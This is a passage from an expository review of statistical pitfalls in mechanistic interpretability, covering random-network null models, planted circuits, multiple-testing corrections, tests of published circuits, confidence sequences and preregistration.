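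Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, avoided the problem of memory by using 84 small circuits built from known programs. Their agent, HyVE, tested up to three hypotheses per component by intervening on the component, and added each refuted hypothesis to the prompt for the next. If all three failed, it kept the last as a tentative answer. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it chose the right role out of five for 79% of components, compared with 73% without the testing stage.

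The main weakness was in testing the hypotheses. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest experiments, but only 52% of its code runs succeeded. Claude's code runs succeeded 93% of the time, but its plans often left part of the hypothesis untested. Claude Code, a general-purpose agent without HyVE's fixed steps, intervened on the network in only 15 of 31 cases. In four cases it never loaded the network and instead inferred the task from examples.

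Repeated attempts also raise the chance of accepting a false hypothesis. If a false hypothesis passes a test 10% of the time, an agent that independently tests three false hypotheses will accept at least one about 27% of the time. In HyVE's benchmark, such errors can be detected because the programs are known. The correct algorithm for an ordinary language model is not known, so someone has to test the accepted hypothesis again with an experiment the agent did not use to reach it.

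One advantage agents have over human researchers is that they can log every attempt. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, describe an agent that records the tests and numerical results for each hypothesis. Such a log would show how many alternatives were tried, which is missing from Redwood's record. Another agent could audit the log. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an agent that checks interpretability papers against their code and data. However, rerunning the same code on the same data will reproduce a result even if it arose by chance.

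### Substantive reasons and new tests

Structural equation modellers advise changing a model only for a substantive reason and then testing the revised model on new data. Requiring a reason stops few researchers, because they can easily justify changes in their own field, and a language model can produce a justification even more easily.

In a network, though, a researcher can often check the reason for a revision separately from the fit. Redwood's researchers could see in the attention patterns that three heads attended to earlier copies of the same piece of text. In the logic task, adding "A and B" to the algorithm implied that the network should represent "A and B" somewhere, so the researchers could look for that representation. The first half of the advice is therefore stricter for networks, where a revision should predict something measurable besides a better score on the test that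 prompted it.

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) criticises IIA for requiring researchers to postulate an algorithm before studying the network. That requirement would seriously restrict exploration, but a final test needs an algorithm specified in advance. Researchers can explore freely on one set of inputs, write down the algorithm and its membership rule, and then compute IIA on another set.

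The advice to test a revised hypothesis on new data therefore carries over almost unchanged. The exception is a task with very few possible inputs, such as the 64 logical expressions, where the researcher has to set some aside before the search begins because there are no new ones to collect afterwards.

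## Checks against random networks, planted mechanisms and repeated testing

A hypothesis can pass a test on new inputs because it is right, or because the same analysis would have produced a good score on almost any network. In 2009, neuroscientists demonstrated the second possibility by putting a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showing it photographs of people in social situations, and asking it to judge the people's emotions. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotional situations. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to look significant by chance.

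*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "dead salmon" for the failure in which an analysis returns an explanation even when researchers run it on a system known to lack the mechanism. Such a system is a null model, and a network with random weights is the simplest example.

### Random networks as null models

The paper's worked example is BERT, a 2018 language model, with all its weights set at random. The researchers ran the model on 300 sentences from film reviews. In each layer, they found the main directions along which the activations varied and correlated each direction with whether the review was positive. Some correlations were significant without a correction for multiple tests. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

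A correction for repeated testing should remove the correlations, but the probe's accuracy is harder to dismiss. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so a classifier can learn which activations go with words like "awful". The accuracy is real, even though the network has learned nothing.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four ways in which an explanation can fail:

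- **Estimation error:** the result varies with the sample, the random seed or the settings, or the researcher has not corrected for multiple tests.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly.
- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **Mismatch between measurement and claim:** for example, a researcher decodes a concept from a network's activations and concludes that the network computes it.

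The random BERT case involves both estimation error and a mismatch. Null models help mainly with the mismatch and do little about non-identifiability. For example, a circuit that includes only one of two redundant edges can still beat every random network.

To turn the comparison into a test, a researcher runs the same analysis on B random networks and computes

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1).

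If three of 100 random networks do so, p is 4/101, or 0.04. With B random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1), so 20 are just enough for p to fall below 0.05.

With 100 random networks, the test changed the conclusions of three probing experiments. For film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was significantly better than the probes on random networks. For parts of speech, only the probes on the middle layers were significantly better. The third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160M. The embeddings, which represent each piece of a word before the first layer, already explained about 45% of the variance, and they still explained about 38% after a pass through random layers. The trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones, and the difference was clearly significant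 by the end of the network. If the trained layers had been compared only with guessing, they would have seemed to add information that was already in the embeddings.

The result for film reviews leaves open whether BERT uses sentiment. BERT's advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, and a test with more sentences might have detected that advantage.

The choice of null determines which alternative explanation a good score rules out.

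| Null model | What a clearly better score rules out | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | The score comes only from the input words, the architecture and the flexibility of the method | Whether training produced the particular mechanism in the hypothesis |
| Random layers on trained embeddings | The embeddings already held all the information | Which layer adds the rest |
| One layer reset | That layer's learned weights make no difference to the score | Whether the network uses what the layer adds |
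| An early checkpoint, saved during training | The result was already there at that stage | Whether it appeared together with the ability in question |
| Shuffled labels | The probe fits arbitrary labels equally well | Whether the network computed the information or received it |

Failing to beat an early checkpoint is weaker evidence of an artefact than failing to beat a random network, because the checkpoint may already contain part of the mechanism. Another proposed null randomly rotates a layer's activations. It can test claims about individual units, but a linear probe can learn to undo the rotation.

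A random network is also a poor null for circuits. It gives "Mary" and "John" almost the same logit, so a circuit has almost no difference to preserve, and faithfulness becomes meaningless because it is calculated by dividing by that difference. Random circuits inside the trained network are a more useful null. For alignment maps, random networks did reveal the overly flexible non-linear maps, but detecting parasite features still requires decoy algorithms.

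Structural equation modellers have a much weaker equivalent of the random-network check. Their comparative fit index compares a model with a null in which the variables are unrelated, and almost every serious model beats that null. They cannot study people whose minds have the usual architecture but random connections, whereas a network researcher can create such a system in seconds. Probes are quick to retrain on it, but fitting one alignment map on Llama-3.1-8B took 95 minutes, and at that rate 20 nulls would take about 32 hours.

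### Planting a known circuit

Beating a null model shows that an analysis has found some structure, though it may be the wrong one. Structural equation modellers use simulated populations to check whether the structure is correct. Interpretability researchers can do the same by planting a circuit in a network and testing whether a search recovers it.

Tracr, a tool from 2023, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know its circuit exactly. But the network differs greatly from a trained one, since most of its weights and activations are zero. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) therefore used such circuits as templates for training more realistic networks. The collection has 86 networks, 85 with circuits from compiled programs and one with a simplified version of the Mary-and-John circuit.

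Their method trains each network to match its program on interchange interventions. If training swaps only the units in the planted circuit, units outside it can also learn to affect the output, and the circuit is no longer the whole mechanism. For example, a network meant to compute 3x + 2 using only one of its three units could come to use the other two as well. The stricter method also swaps units outside the circuit and penalises any change in the output. The 16 main networks reached 100% on both kinds of swap in validation data.

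Gupta and colleagues then ran several search methods on these 16 networks. They scored each search by the probability that it ranked a random edge from the true circuit above a random edge from outside it. When a score from ACDC was compared with one from a method that learns a mask over nodes, ACDC's was higher about 74% of the time (p ≈ 0.0004), although the two methods had seemed about equally good on circuits that people had found by hand. ACDC also scored higher than EAP, but did not differ significantly from EAP-IG.

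A comparison on 16 networks can easily miss a moderate difference, so it does not establish Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks. Planting the mechanisms may have contributed to EAP's poor result. The networks had very small gradients, possibly because training had continued until every swap succeeded, and EAP relies on gradients at a single point.

The proposal to use the collection as a minimum standard has a similar problem. It assumes that a method that fails on these small networks will also fail on large ones, which is true only if the planted circuits are easier to find in every relevant respect. If planting flattens the gradients, a method could fail on these networks and still work on an ordinary one.

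The evidence that planted networks are realistic is mixed. Their weights have nearly the same distribution as those of ordinarily trained networks, and removing the nodes that ACDC rejected affected their accuracy in a way that was closer to ordinary networks than to Tracr's. But each planted network is very small and performs a single task. Replacing activations with zeros also revealed effects from nodes outside the planted circuits, while swapping activations or replacing them with averages did not, so the circuits are known only for certain kinds of replacement. Rankings of methods may not carry over to pretrained models, since EAP-IG led Geng and colleagues' comparison on planted circuits but seldom led in pretrained models.

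Known circuits still help separate two sources of error. A search may fail to propose the right circuit, or its measure of fit may prefer a worse one. Geng and colleagues constructed the candidates from planted circuits instead of searching for them, so any wrong choice had to come from the measure.

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) trains a program to locate circuits, using networks whose circuits are known. InterpBench had too few distinct cases for this, so the researchers added more. They used 25 cases for cross-validation and held out 16. They kept related cases on the same side of the split so that the program couldn't score well on a held-out network just because it had already seen a closely related one.

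To make the setting more realistic, *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) plants a behaviour in a real language model by fine-tuning it through small added modules. Training examples of the behaviour may change only a designated set of units in those modules, while all other examples may change any unit. If removing the designated set eliminates the behaviour on new prompts, any circuit for it should lie within the set. The researchers can then catch a search that selects units outside the set, but they cannot check its choices within the set because they don't know which of those units form the circuit. The whole set may even fail to produce the behaviour on its own, because it can include units that suppress the behaviour.

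Structural equation modellers face the same trade-off. Green and Thompson's hospital data, for example, were realistic but had no known true model. Simulations in both fields are most reliable for finding faults, such as a search missing a planted circuit. If the search finds the circuit, that shows only that it works under the simulated conditions.

### The price of correcting for many tests

The dead salmon's apparent brain activity would have disappeared with a correction for multiple tests. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 30 candidate parameters, each has to be significant at 0.05/30, or 0.0017, and the cutoff for a modification index rises from 3.84 to 9.9. If all 30 parameters are zero and the tests are independent, the chance of freeing at least one falls from 79% to about 5%.

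*A Monte Carlo Investigation of Methods for Controlling Type I Errors* simulated specification searches that tested each parameter at the 5% level, applied the Bonferroni correction, or used a simultaneous procedure. When every candidate parameter was truly zero, testing each at the 5% level freed parameters far too often, the simultaneous procedure was too strict, and Bonferroni came closest to the intended error rate. Bonferroni also controlled errors best when some candidates were nonzero, particularly when recalculated at each step for the number of parameters tested.

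Stricter tests have less power. Suppose two variables have a true correlation of 0.2, the model fixes it at zero, and the sample has 200 people. The simultaneous cutoff below is the usual one that covers every combination of 30 parameters at once.

| Candidates and correction | Cutoff for the index | Chance of detecting the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1, none needed | 3.84 | 81% |
| 30, Bonferroni | 9.9 | 38% |
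| 69, Bonferroni | 11.4 | 29% |
| 178, Bonferroni | 13.2 | 21% |
| 30, simultaneous | 43.8 | Below 0.01% |

The last two Bonferroni rows use the sizes of Green and Thompson's two candidate lists. Green and Thompson give the same warning about power and recommend corrections mainly for large samples.

Cribbie (2007), in *Multiplicity Control in Structural Equation Modeling*, compared corrected and uncorrected tests on a related problem, in which researchers test 20 or 30 paths that they hypothesised in advance. When some of these paths were zero, uncorrected testing produced at least one false positive in 21% to 62% of samples. With 200 people, tests with the Bonferroni correction detected at most 8% of the real paths, compared with 24% to 53% for uncorrected tests. With 1,000 people and a larger model in which every path was real, uncorrected tests detected all the paths in 87% of samples,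 compared with 5% for Bonferroni.

Cribbie recommends controlling the false discovery rate instead, the expected share of false results among those declared significant. The researcher sorts k p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 times its rank divided by k. That p-value and all those before it count as significant. For the p-values 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.20, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three are significant. Only the first would be significant with a Bonferroni correction, and the first four would be with no correction.

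In the simulations with 1,000 people and some false paths, this procedure classified every path correctly in 27% to 64% of samples, more often than any other procedure. With 200 people, no procedure classified every path correctly in any sample. Another remedy reduces the Bonferroni penalty when parameters are correlated, since correlated tests provide fewer independent chances of error. *Significance Testing in Structural Equation Modeling* (2017) reports that this raised power without producing more false results.

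The loss of statistical power is a smaller problem in networks than in psychology. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so a Bonferroni correction over all of them requires each effect to be 4.8 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a given effect, a researcher then needs about four times as many prompts. A psychologist with 178 candidates needs only 2.5 times as many people, but recruiting them usually costs far more than running the extra prompts.

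With enough prompts, almost every edge has a detectable effect, however small, so zero is a poor standard of comparison even after correcting for repeated testing. A significance test for a circuit is more informative if it compares an edge with something a researcher would regard as useless.

### Testing six published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, set such standards for six circuits. Two were in networks compiled by Tracr, and the other four came from earlier research on trained networks. An ideal circuit should pass three tests:

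- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full network should each do better on about half the prompts. The circuit fails if the evidence puts its share of wins outside the range from 40% to 60%.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, how well the rest of the network does on a prompt should be unrelated to how well the full network does on it.
- **Minimality:** every edge should matter more than most useless ones. To learn what a useless edge looks like, the researchers add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges, and record the change. They repeat this 1,000 or 10,000 times. An edge fails if the evidence shows that it does not exceed 90% of these changes.

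| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing repeated text | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Mary-and-John | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Only the two circuits in GPT-2 small failed every test. Removing about 20% of the edges from the Mary-and-John circuit, or about 50% from the later-year circuit, caused little loss of faithfulness.

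The published circuits were still far better than random ones. In GPT-2 small, both published circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the network's edges. Random circuits provide the null model that random weights could not, although they are a weak baseline.

Removing a circuit was a less reliable test. Removing either circuit in GPT-2 small did more damage than removing the entire network when activations were replaced with resampled ones, but not when they were replaced with zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage after removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

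A small sample makes it easier for a faulty circuit to pass any of the three tests, because a circuit passes unless the researcher finds evidence against it. Suppose a circuit beats the full network on 70% of prompts, which is clearly outside the permitted range. At the 5% level, it would pass the equivalence test about 89% of the time with 20 prompts, but only about 10% of the time with 200. For the same reason, the chi-square test is more likely to accept wrong structural equation models in small samples. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault.

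In the minimality test, the Bonferroni correction reduces the risk of calling a necessary edge useless by requiring stronger evidence against each edge as the number of edges grows. This makes it easier for a published circuit to pass, whereas in a specification search the correction makes it harder to justify adding a parameter. The choice of comparison edges can also make the test too easy to pass. The circuit for Python documentation passed even though removing some of its edges did no harm. The random edges used for comparison had effects of almost exactly zero, so even a negligible effect exceeded them.

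### Stopping early and searching for failures

Ordinary tests are valid only if the researcher fixed the number of prompts beforehand. But people often check the score as it comes in and stop when it looks convincing. A researcher who applies a 5% test after each of ten equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, will find an effect about 19% of the time when none exists.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes evaluations that stay valid under such checking. They use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with at least a 95% probability of all containing the true average. A researcher can therefore check the results after every prompt and stop at any point. The simplest version divides the permitted 5% chance of error among all possible sample sizes. For a score between 0 and 1 and a sample of 1,000, its interval extends 0.095 on either side of the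 sample average, compared with 0.043 for the same kind of bound with a sample size fixed in advance.

A second version recovers much of that precision by using the variation in the scores. For each possible value of the average, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against that value. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so the researcher rejects the value if the gambler reaches 20. With 2,000 Mary-and-John prompts, this narrowed the interval from 0.070 to about 0.005 on either side.

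The method also lets a researcher concentrate on interventions that have already revealed failures. To keep the average unbiased, it weights each result in inverse proportion to how much the researcher has oversampled that intervention. If an intervention that should make up 10% of the tests makes up 20%, each of its results gets half the usual weight. Some draws always come from the original distribution, so no single result gets an enormous weight.

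In these experiments, targeting sampling based on past failures did not reduce the median number of tests needed. In five runs each, the median number needed to show that a poor network fell below the required fidelity was 88 with plain random sampling and 118 with targeted sampling. To certify a good network, the medians were 1,217 and 3,800. Targeted sampling may still be worthwhile for collecting examples of failure.

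Asiaee tested five Mary-and-John circuits of 3 to 13 heads by copying the heads' activations from an ordinary run into a run on a corrupted prompt. The circuits recovered between 95.9% and 97.2% of the behaviour on average, and fewer than 120 prompts were enough to certify a recovery of at least 90% for each. Recovery differed so little between 3 heads and 13 that the test seems too lenient to show which heads belong in the circuit.

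Another experiment shows why a null model is needed. Asiaee removed half the units from one layer of networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, then checked whether swaps still gave the same answers as in the full network. When each remaining unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, a layer with randomly chosen units agreed 95.4% of the time and was certified for at least 90% agreement. When the chance was 50%, no method of choosing units came near 90%. The certificate in the first case was statistically correct, but it did not show that the chosen units were the right ones. Asiaee says that the method reliably estimates a chosen score but does not establish that the score measures the mechanism.

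### Why corrections need a count

A confidence sequence accounts for repeated looks at one hypothesis. But if a researcher tries K circuits and reports the best, each interval may use only 1/K of the permitted error, so the correction requires knowing K. If a researcher tests 20 false hypotheses but mentions and corrects for only five, each test uses a level of 0.01, and the chance of at least one false result is 18% instead of the intended 5%.

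In a specification search, K includes every parameter the search could have freed, not only the changes the researcher made. Green and Thompson call this set the search family. The family can also change after each modification, and a correction calculated for the first round does not cover later choices that depend on that round's results.

ACDC's family of tests is easy to define because the program tests each edge of a known graph. A researcher who also tries four thresholds and three kinds of replacement value has 12 versions of the search to report. In distributed alignment search, the researcher can count the layers, word positions and algorithms tried, but not the maps, because gradient descent moves through a continuous range of rotations. Decoy algorithms suit this method better than a count because they undergo the same optimisation, however many maps it passes through.

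Researchers don't need to count the versions they tried during a search if the final score comes from a test set they cannot see. Mueller and colleagues score submissions to the MIB benchmark's public leaderboards on a private test set. For circuits, participants upload either finished circuits of several sizes or importance scores for every component. Even if they try a thousand versions on the public data first, the private score of a single submission will be unbiased.

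That protection weakens as people make repeated submissions. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition that used the benchmark, says that the leaderboard will stay open. If 100 equally good submissions have private scores with a standard error of 0.01, the highest score will be about 0.025 too high. A leaderboard therefore needs its own count of submissions and occasionally a new test set. A private test set ranks methods only on the benchmark's tasks, so a researcher who publishes a circuit for another behaviour needs another safeguard.

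Researchers who preregister a study write down their hypothesis, measure, sample and analysis before they see the results, so readers can compare the plan with the paper. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists preregistration among the reforms that psychology adopted after many published findings failed to replicate, and suggests it for interpretability. A registered plan could set the templates, replacement values, threshold, null model and stopping rule in advance. It would also provide K, since any hypothesis missing from the plan would count as exploratory.

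A registered plan cannot make a poor measure valid or distinguish two circuits that pass the same tests. Requiring registration for all work would also be a mistake, because people have to explore a network before they have a hypothesis worth registering. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise exempts exploratory work from its framework.

Preregistration is also harder to enforce for networks than for surveys. A psychologist who registers a plan before interviewing anyone cannot have seen the answers. But GPT-2 small has been public since 2019, so a researcher can run the complete experiment, keep the hypothesis that worked, and then register it. Testing on new random prompts from the same templates would not expose this, because the researcher already knows roughly what results they will give. For the plan to constrain the researcher, part of the test has to be unavailable to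 them when they register it. Another team could write the final templates and keep them private, or the plan could name a model that its developer has not yet released.
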